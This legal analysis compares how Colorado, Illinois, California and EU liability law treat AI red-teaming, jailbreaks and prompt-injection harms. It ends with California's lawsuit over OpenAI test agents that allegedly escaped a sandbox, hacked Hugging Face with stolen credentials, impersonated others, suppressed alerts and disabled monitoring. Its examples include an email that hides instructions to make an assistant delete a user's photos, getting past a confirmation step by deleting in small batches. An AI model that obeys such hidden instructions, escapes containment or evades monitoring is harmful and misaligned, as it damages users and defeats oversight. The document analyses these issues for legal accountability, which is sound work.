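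No company ever used the defence in Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Lawmakers postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026, and a federal lawsuit challenged it before that date. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 Act will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's legal challenge delays it.

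The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mainly requires companies to disclose how they use automated decision-making and to let people challenge the results. It replaces the testing defence with a 60-day period to cure a violation after notice from the attorney general (Byte Back, 2026). The period applies only if the attorney general considers a cure possible, and the attorney general does not have to offer it to a company that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The rule expires on 1 January 2030.

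Under the new law, red-teaming can create a duty instead of a defence, because a developer must tell the organisations that use its decision-making system about known limitations and risks. If a developer sells software that ranks CVs, and its red team finds that hidden instructions can push an applicant to the top, it probably has to tell employers. If it doesn't, it may be knowingly violating the law and could lose its right to a cure period. A developer that never tested would have no known risk to disclose, so it would be in a better position on this point. This discourages testing, though employers who buy such software may insist on it anyway.

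Complying with Colorado's new law is not a defence under other laws, and the Act expressly preserves existing rights under product liability law.

### Illinois's proposed immunity for the largest disasters

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from claims by injured people as well as by the state. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on 4 February 2026. It is separate from SB 315, the audit law Illinois later enacted.

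Illinois's bill would have covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing power. A covered developer that met the bill's conditions could not "be held liable for critical harms". The threshold for critical harm was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. New York's first RAISE Act defined critical harm in almost exactly the same way, but used the definition to determine which models developers could not release.

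To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its risk assessments at release. The developer also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the bill would have removed ordinary negligence claims.

The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, and how the developer judged whether the safeguards worked. It also had to state "whether and how" outsiders would assess the model. The bill set no minimum for any of this. Large developers already publish similar documents under California's SB 53, so qualifying for the immunity would have taken them little extra work. A developer did not need new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from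 one it had already evaluated.

Suppose a stranger uses a new jailbreak to obtain instructions for a nerve agent and seriously injures 120 people. The developer had followed its protocol but left out an inexpensive filter that its competitors used. The victims could argue negligence, because a reasonable developer would have installed the filter. Under SB 3444, their claims would fail unless they could prove recklessness. If the attack had injured 99 people and caused little property damage, the immunity would not have applied and all 99 could have sued for negligence. The bill would therefore have protected developers most in the worst cases, where damages might otherwise bankrupt them. A supporter could call that its purpose, but it would have left the victims of a disaster with less recourse than the victims of a smaller attack.

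The immunity did not require developers to follow the protocol after release. A developer that promised to monitor for new jailbreaks and then neglected to do so would have lost its protection only if the neglect was reckless.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for the Code of Practice. Following the Code would thus have given developers more legal protection in Illinois than in the EU, where it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Another route was an agreement that gave a federal agency access to the developer's models for evaluation and allowed the government to release information about models already on the market.

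These two routes were carelessly worded. A developer that used either one would "be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which also contains the rule on recklessness, so a reckless developer could have argued that it was immune too. The stakes were high enough for a developer to try this argument, though a court would probably have rejected it, because signing a code is hardly a way to comply with a rule against recklessly causing a disaster.

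OpenAI supported the bill, which critics considered unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, although the company would probably have qualified easily for the immunity as a signatory of the EU's Code. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and then, on 22 May 2026, returned it to the Assignments committee, where it had started. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record lists that as the last action and shows no vote on the bill. Even if it had passed, the Act would have stopped applying once federal law imposed overlapping requirements, as the FRONTIER Act in Congress might.

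### California's shield for certified models shrinks to evidence

In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would originally have let private certifiers protect AI developers from some lawsuits. Under the March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have designated the certifiers, each with its own plan for testing whether developers took "heightened care". If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

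Academics and civil society experts who supported the bill argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. For example, a certifier could have added a new kind of jailbreak to its tests within weeks.

In its analysis, the committee strongly criticised the defence because it would have protected everyone who used a certified model, including careless customers. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued either the company or the developer. The state could have revoked the certifier's designation, but that would not have helped the family, because the defence depended only on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury.

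The analysis also warned that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards, and that certified companies would have little reason to look for new dangers. The second problem is especially serious for jailbreaks, because a certificate records how a model performed against the attacks known when it was tested.

Consumer lawyers argued that the shield was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had met a good safety standard, and the court could decide how much that proved. Industry groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague, and the trade association TechNet worried that certifiers would exclude industry's views.

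In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A claimant could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence that the court accepted. This would have given developers little extra protection, because people who sue in negligence normally have to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. It would also have done little against a strict liability claim.

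Lawmakers removed even this presumption when they rewrote the certification scheme, as the bill's successive digests on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page show. Developers would no longer gain a legal advantage from joining the scheme. By January 2026, when the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) analysis described the new version, TechNet was complaining that it lacked "clear incentives".

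Governor Newsom approved the final version on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page has the text. The state must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, though Newsom has ordered officials to do so sooner. Developers do not have to hire these organisations. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

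This rule can help either party. A developer can show that an independent auditor attacked its model for six weeks and found no serious weakness. But the rule refers to an audit that somebody performed, whether or not the developer passed it. An injured person could therefore use an audit that found a weakness to show that the developer knew about it and released the model anyway.

### Comparing the designs

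| Law or bill | What earns protection | Against whom | What forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Act: testing defence (in force) | Discovering a violation through testing or another listed route | Attorney general | Nothing stated; courts may require a fix |
| Texas Act: misuse defence (in force) | Another person used the system in a prohibited way | Attorney general | Nothing stated |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed before it took effect) | Discovering and curing a violation, and following a recognised risk framework | Attorney general | Leaving the violation uncured or not following a framework |
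| Colorado's 2026 Act (from January 2027) | Curing a violation within 60 days of notice | Attorney general | Missing the deadline; knowing or repeated violations can also remove the right to a cure period |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | Publishing a protocol and report and following the protocol until release, or using the EU or federal route | The state and injured people, for critical harms only | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly |
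| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Certification of the model at the time of injury | People suing for injury or property damage | Intentional misconduct, or losing certification before the injury |
| California SB 813, as amended in April 2025 | The same certification, which creates a presumption of due care for developers | People suing for injury or property damage | Contrary evidence that the court accepts |
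| California SB 813, as enacted | No immunity; an audit to an identified standard counts as evidence | People suing over harm from AI | Not applicable; the court weighs the audit with other evidence |

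## The EU's new product liability rules: what a breach of the safety rules proves

The EU made it easier for injured people to sue AI developers while American lawmakers were debating how to shield developers that test their models. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires the maker of a defective product to compensate people harmed by the product, even if the maker was not careless, and it now counts software as a product. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that the product was defective. A developer that followed every rule gets no presumption that its product was free of defects.

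The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one, until the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether it covered software, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

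A chatbot launched in June 2026 could still come under the new rules, because a substantial modification, even one delivered as an update, makes a product new. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and changes the hazard or raises the risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that a similar test in the Blue Guide, the EU's official guide to its product rules, suits firmware updates and separate patches. The test is harder to apply to a model that changes every few weeks.

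### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property (unless they use it only for work), and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. They must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market.

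These limits exclude many of the harms that attacks cause. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves justify a claim. The applicant who lost an interview to someone who hid instructions in a CV would get nothing under the directive. Neither would a user whose assistant leaked her medical records, though she could still sue under data protection law. Someone whose assistant was tricked into sending a thief €2,000 would probably have no claim either, because the loss is likely to be purely financial.

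If an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not claim, but a patient injured by the shutdown might. The patient would face another obstacle, because recital 13 counts software as a product but excludes information. If a criminal jailbroke a chatbot, copied the attack code it wrote and ran the code himself, the chatbot's developer could argue that information caused the harm. The patient could reply that the chatbot had to run to write the code, and that the same recital recognises damage that software causes "through its execution". The developer's argument is strongest for written advice and weakest for an agent that carries out the attack itself.

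Claimants can sue the company that made the AI product and the maker of a defective component, such as a licensed language model. If the maker is outside the EU, as most leading developers are, claimants can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. The rules also cover free products if a company supplies them commercially. Open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

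Neither a contract nor a national law may limit what a company owes an injured person under the directive. A member state therefore could not protect developers from these claims with the kind of immunity that Illinois's SB 3444 proposed.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months to go. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

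Germany has since completed its law. Parliament passed it on 8 October, and the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. The law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, who also found that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In a country that is late, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company on the directive alone, although courts must read existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

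In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive for people who sue on the basis of fault. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), it would have given people suing over a high-risk system access to documentation of how the system worked. If the provider refused to comply with a disclosure order, the court would have presumed that the provider had breached its duty of care. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) records that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the Council. The withdrawal matters most for harms that the product directive does not cover, since a person with a purely financial loss must usually still prove fault with whatever evidence national procedure allows.

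Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want to revive the proposal, and in October 2026 they called for a new AI liability law (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. However, the AI Act does not provide for compensation.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new law to cover testing and development as well. The product directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. The directive would therefore often not cover a model that escapes from a test and injures people.

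### When is a model that can be tricked defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, not how careful the maker was, so a company could red-team a model for six months and still sell a defective product.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, its connections to other products, and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". Recital 32 adds that a cybersecurity vulnerability can itself make a product defective. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, so a warning about prompt injection in the terms of use would not protect the maker of an easily manipulated assistant. A better product's existence is not enough to prove a defect, so a claimant could not win merely by showing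 that a competitor's model is harder to break.

The directive does not settle how much safety the public can expect from a technology that nobody can fully secure. A developer would argue that nobody can expect an unbreakable model when government testers have broken nearly all the models they have tested. A claimant would answer that the test is what people are *entitled* to expect, not what they have got used to, and that a model too easy to manipulate should not be in charge of people's files. Courts will probably be most willing to find a defect where a known, inexpensive measure would have stopped the attack, although a claimant does not strictly have to prove that such a measure existed.

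The first successful claim against a model could make later ones much easier. Under recital 30, a court should be able to find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Everyone using a given version of a hosted model is, in effect, using the same item.

### Getting hold of the test records

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to compile its records in a form that a non-specialist can understand.

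For an AI developer, relevant evidence could include red-team logs, internal messages about known weaknesses, and the technical file that only authorities can otherwise see under the AI Act. Reed Smith warns that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. In those states, a claimant might be able to read an in-house lawyer's memo calling a jailbreak a serious danger.

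Claimants must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but a court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the claimant shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk of the damage suffered
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use

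Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. Under recital 48, someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to benefit from this rule. The company can contest every presumption.

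### Why a breach counts for more than compliance

Suppose two companies make AI-controlled infusion pumps, and an outsider feeds each pump false sensor readings that make it give a patient an overdose. The first maker ignored the AI Act's security requirements. If those requirements count under the directive, the patient only has to prove the breach, and the maker must then prove that its pump was safe enough. The second maker met every requirement, so the patient harmed by its pump has to prove the defect, unless another presumption helps. The court may still decide that the public was entitled to a safer pump, because compliance is only one of many circumstances it considers.

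Complying with the law is a complete defence only if compliance caused the defect, for example because a law required every pump to accept commands over an insecure channel. The AI Act will rarely give developers this defence, since Article 15 lets providers choose their own technical measures.

This asymmetry makes sense if safety law sets a minimum, since regulators cannot foresee every attack and the developer knows its own product better than they do. Compliance still helps the developer, because it removes one of the easiest ways for a claimant to establish a presumption of defect and leaves records for contesting other grounds for the presumption. The AI Act's presumption of conformity helps only indirectly, by making a breach harder for a claimant to show.

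The claimant may not need the presumption for some breaches. A product that lacks the safety required by law is defective under Article 7, so a pump that was less resilient than the AI Act requires might be defective by definition. The presumption is more useful for breaches that do not directly make a product dangerous. Recital 46 gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required way to log its operation.

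### Do Articles 15 and 55 of the AI Act count?

The directive does not define "mandatory product safety requirements". Recital 46 names the EU's general product safety regulation as a source of such requirements but does not mention the AI Act. No court has decided the point.

The case for counting Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attack, as a product safety rule is strong. The Act uses the methods of product safety law, such as conformity assessments and the CE mark. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that assessing cybersecurity risk is a product safety obligation in its own right, because the Blue Guide's concept of product safety includes "safety-related aspects of cyber risks".

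A developer could argue that Article 15 is not purely a safety rule, because it also protects fundamental rights such as fair treatment in hiring. It could also argue that an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity is too vague to breach, but this argument is weaker because the vagueness mostly makes a breach harder to prove. Article 15 probably counts as a safety rule when a breach endangers someone's health, as with the pump. It is less clear that it counts when someone loses her files, though she could argue that the AI Act protects fundamental rights, including the protection of personal data.

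The argument has no practical effect yet, because Article 15 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Nobody can breach it during the first year of the new liability rules.

Article 55, on models with systemic risk, already applies, but it fits the directive less well. The presumption arises when a product does not comply, whereas Article 55 mainly requires a company to evaluate its model, test it and report incidents. A developer could also argue that Article 55 exists to prevent large-scale harm rather than one person's loss. A claimant could reply that the duty to mitigate systemic risks concerns the safety of the model itself, and that someone injured in a large attack has suffered the harm the rule is meant to prevent. That reply is fairly convincing if the attack was a disaster, but weak in other cases. A breach of the Code of Practice would not trigger the presumption on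 its own, because the Code is voluntary.

The Cyber Resilience Act more clearly imposes mandatory cybersecurity requirements on the products it covers. But *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) explains that the Act requires manufacturers to assess risks, handle vulnerabilities and ship updates, not to sell products free of vulnerabilities. A company could do all this properly and still sell an assistant that strangers can manipulate. The claimant would then have to prove the defect another way.

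### Updates, new attacks and outside attackers

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. For a model hosted by its developer, that is as long as the service runs. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a developer that doesn't fix a newly discovered jailbreak may have to pay for the harm that follows. If a user ignores an update that would have prevented the damage, the court may reduce or refuse compensation.

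Developers also have a state-of-knowledge defence. A developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the developer knew, so not testing does not help a developer establish this defence.

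Whether a developer can use the defence after a new jailbreak depends on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is the model's failure to resist one wording that nobody had thought of, developers could use the defence often. If it is the model's general tendency to obey instructions hidden in documents, the defence fails, because researchers have known about that tendency for years. The second description fits the directive better, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have *discovered* the defect, not on whether anyone could have fixed it. So the lack of a complete remedy, which lowers what developers must achieve under the AI Act, does not give them this defence. The defence could cover a truly new class of attack, at least until knowledge of it became accessible.

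Member states may depart from this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for harm from the same new attack on the same model.

Under Article 13, a company remains fully liable to the injured person when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Texas's misuse defence, by contrast, lets a third party's act reduce the developer's liability in lawsuits by the state. In the EU, only fault by the injured person, or by someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the compensation. A user who jailbreaks his own assistant and gets hurt may therefore receive little or nothing.

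### An assistant deletes a user's photographs

Suppose a woman in Munich uses an AI assistant, launched in March 2027, to manage her private email and files. A stranger sends her a message with hidden text telling the assistant to delete her photographs and empty the recycle bin. The assistant does both, and she has no back-up. A recovery firm charges her €1,800 to restore most of the pictures.

She can claim the €1,800 if the assistant was defective. Compensation for her distress over the rest depends on national law. If she had kept a free back-up, she would have had no material loss to claim. Photographs she also used for her business would not count, although a laptop used for both work and private life would.

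Article 15 does not apply because the assistant is an ordinary consumer product, not a high-risk system. Suppose first that the company tested it thoroughly. The company added a confirmation step for large deletions, then sent the assistant 10,000 emails with hidden instructions. Four of them still caused permanent deletions. The attacker got around the confirmation step by having the assistant delete the photographs in small batches.

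The court orders the company to disclose its test records. The company will argue that a failure rate of 0.04% is as safe as the public can expect. The woman will point out that if five million users each receive one such email a year, about 2,000 of them will lose files. The records also prove that the company knew about the danger, which rules out the state-of-knowledge defence. She can also ask why the assistant was able to empty the bin, when keeping deleted files for 30 days would have made the attack almost harmless. The company could still win, but it would find that last question hard to answer.

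If the company never tested the assistant against attack, it has no test records to disclose. A court probably could not presume a defect from their absence, because the company has to disclose only evidence it has. The company also avoids handing over a document that proves it knew about the problem. But the woman's expert can send the same email to a new account and record what happens. The woman can then argue that a defect is likely and that the system's complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. If the court agrees, the company has to prove that its assistant was safe enough, and it has no data to support that. The state-of-knowledge defence fails here too, because other people knew about hidden instructions even if this company did not.

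The lack of testing would matter more in a high-risk system sold after the AI Act's rules apply, such as an assistant that assesses applications for public benefits and stores the applicants' private documents. The Act requires providers to test such systems, so failing to test would itself be a breach. If the court accepted that this requirement was a product safety rule meant to protect people's data, it would start by presuming the untested system defective.

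Few people would go to court alone over €1,800. But the directive lets someone sue on behalf of a group of injured people, where EU or national law provides for this. If 2,000 users had each paid the same amount to recover their files, the company would face a claim for €3.6 million.

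## US lawsuits: compliance as evidence, and California's case against OpenAI

An American whose AI assistant deleted her photographs could not rely on anything like the EU directive and would sue under her state's negligence or product liability law, much of which judges made. Judges treat safety statutes roughly as the directive does. Violating a statute can establish fault, and complying with it is evidence of care but not conclusive. No court appears to have decided how this applies to the new state laws on AI testing, none of which has been in force for a full year. California's attorney general relied on much older laws when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over tests that went wrong.

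### What a breach proves

The usual starting point is the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and lawyers. Courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Under section 14, a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute is meant to prevent the type of accident the violation caused and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. In the leading case, *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when his buggy and a car collided at night. He had been driving without the lights that New York law required. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the missing lights were negligence in themselves, so the jury was not free to overlook them. The negligence counted, however, only if it had contributed to the collision.

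California's rule is a little more lenient. Under section 669 of its Evidence Code, the court presumes negligence, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

Even when the breach is obvious, a claim can fail because the accident is not the type the law was meant to prevent. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an 1874 English case that American lawyers still study, a shipowner failed to provide the animal pens the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading, not to keep animals from being washed overboard.

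A similar problem could arise under California's SB 53. Suppose a developer skips a red-team test that its safety framework promised, and a stranger jailbreaks the model and shuts down a small clinic's computers. SB 53 concerns only catastrophes, so the clinic's loss, much like that of the owner of the sheep, is not the kind the statute was meant to prevent. A judge might also hesitate to treat the framework as a statutory standard, since the company wrote it. The clinic could still show the jury the broken promise as ordinary evidence of carelessness.

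### What compliance proves

Under section 16 of the Restatement, compliance with a statute is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, but a jury may still find that it should have taken further precautions. The Institute's separate Restatement on products applies the same rule to defects. The US Supreme Court had already applied this idea in *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), when it let a jury consider whether a railway should have had a flagman or a gate at a Detroit crossing, although no statute required one.

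Compliance is a complete defense if the extra precaution would have been illegal. Courts also occasionally accept a statutory standard as sufficient, as California's Supreme Court did in *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). A mother who read only Spanish gave her baby a children's aspirin whose label warned, in English, about a rare and dangerous illness. The baby developed the illness and suffered severe brain damage. The law required warnings only in English, and the court declined to require one in Spanish because legislators and regulators had already addressed the language of warnings and were better placed to decide it.

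To rely on *Ramirez*, a developer would need a statute in which lawmakers had decided the point in dispute, such as how many attacks a model may fail to resist. China's pass rates come closer to this than anything in SB 53, which lets the developer decide what the testing involves. Proof of compliance with SB 53 would therefore show that the developer followed its own plan, but a jury would still have to decide whether the plan was adequate.

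### When a whole industry is careless

Developers could also argue that they tested as thoroughly as their competitors, but a court can find that a whole industry's practice falls short. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather reports, which would have led a careful captain to seek shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unfit for the voyage, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

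Hand later expressed the underlying test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. In practice, the result depends on how much the precaution would reduce *P*. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year, including the value of the harmless requests it blocks, and cuts the yearly chance of a $400 million attack from 3% to 1%. It prevents $8 million in expected losses a year, so the developer should install it even if no competitor has. If the filter only cut the chance to 2.9%, it would prevent $400,000 in expected losses, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, but lawyers do argue about these quantities.

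Industry practice is still useful evidence, since a developer would struggle to argue that a filter is impractical if a competitor already uses it. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), California's Supreme Court held that evidence of industry practice can also be relevant, though not conclusive, in strict liability cases about a product's design.

### When federal law blocks a state claim

Compliance is a much stronger defense if a federal statute displaces state law. Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter burst in his artery during surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after a type of review that averaged 1,200 hours per device. The governing statute barred states from imposing requirements on devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that state negligence and strict liability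 law imposes such requirements, so Riegel's claims failed. A claim that the manufacturer had broken the federal rules could have survived.

The depth of the federal review mattered. Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker part that reached the market through a shorter review, which took about 20 hours and focused mainly on whether the device resembled an existing one.

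*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but Congress had not barred state claims over prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA permission. The court let Levine keep her damages award because Wyeth had no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning.

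AI developers are currently in Wyeth's position. No federal statute sets up an approval process for models that displaces negligence claims, and a developer can normally strengthen a filter whenever it likes. The FRONTIER Act would leave negligence law in place, so it would not give developers the protection Medtronic got.

### Blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

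AB 316 does not make developers automatically liable. They can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or point to somebody else's fault. A developer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided to do it, but it may be able to argue that no careful engineer could have expected an agent to do it. The developer's test records will often decide whether that argument works, because it is very hard to call behaviour unforeseeable if a red team saw something similar a month earlier.

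### The break-in at Hugging Face

Foreseeability is central to California's case against OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models with advanced hacking skills. Hundreds of agents running on these models escaped the research environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the complaint by California Attorney General Rob Bonta. KQED, citing Bloomberg, reported that three models were involved. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

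Containment failed in this incident without a jailbreak, in which an outsider writes a prompt to get past a model's refusals. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. There can be good reasons to do this, since testers cannot learn how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But it leaves the sandbox and the people watching it as the main protection for everyone else.

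A duty to test models therefore needs to come with a duty to contain them during testing. Negligence law already imposes one in principle, because a company that chooses to do something dangerous must do it carefully, even if its reasons are good. So far, AI statutes specify what developers should test for in much more detail than how they should keep the tests from hurting anyone.

### What California alleges

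California Attorney General Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, two months after his office said it was investigating. In his announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. No court has found any of these allegations proved.

The complaint's central factual claim is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. The California Attorney General also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state can prove that some of those episodes came before July and resembled the attack, OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that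 the attack was unforeseeable.

According to a summary on the forum LessWrong (Vinyas, 2026, *Vinyas's Shortform*), the state uses two sets of laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta calls it unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk. He calls OpenAI's safety statements fraudulent, along with the agents' use of impersonation and of stolen or falsified credentials. The last claim treats the agents' deception as the company's own conduct. OpenAI might once have replied that it never told the agents to lie, but AB 316 makes that defense harder if a suit by the state counts as one over harm "to the plaintiff".

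The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the break-ins obstructed the free use of property and that OpenAI's practices threaten anyone in California who has an internet-connected device. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that the state also fears for power grids, hospitals and banks.

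The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and abate the nuisance, that is, fix its cause. Vinyas describes the proposed order as somewhat underspecified. The state also seeks restitution, the profits OpenAI made from unfair competition, legal fees, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group).

The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control counts as one, 80 of them would mean a penalty of $200,000 per defendant. If there is one violation for each Californian who saw a misleading safety promise, a million readers would mean $2.5 billion. Courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

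### Safety promises without SB 53

SB 53 is not among the violations Vinyas lists. The omission is surprising at first, because the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include the safety framework OpenAI published under SB 53, the allegation describes a breach of that Act.

Bonta has not explained why he left out an SB 53 claim, but the older Unfair Competition Law has advantages for him. It covers almost any business practice, while SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk. State officials had already concluded that SB 53 did not require the attack to be reported. SB 53 also excuses misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, but it does not have to prove intent. Bonta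 could ask to add an SB 53 claim later if OpenAI's records support one.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes strong enough to keep them from causing damage outside. The state treats these fairly specific promises as statements about how OpenAI ran its business, which it can compare with what happened. A safety promise can therefore create liability under a general consumer law even where the statute on safety frameworks does not apply. OpenAI could answer that it was describing its aims and usual practice, and that one escape, or even 80, does not make the description false. That answer would be weaker for any statement that the sandboxes were secure if its engineers already knew of escapes.

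Bonta also quotes OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone reports that he cited the company's October announcement that agents inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had published less would have given him less to quote, but Bonta also uses OpenAI's alleged withholding of information against it. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

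### OpenAI's reply

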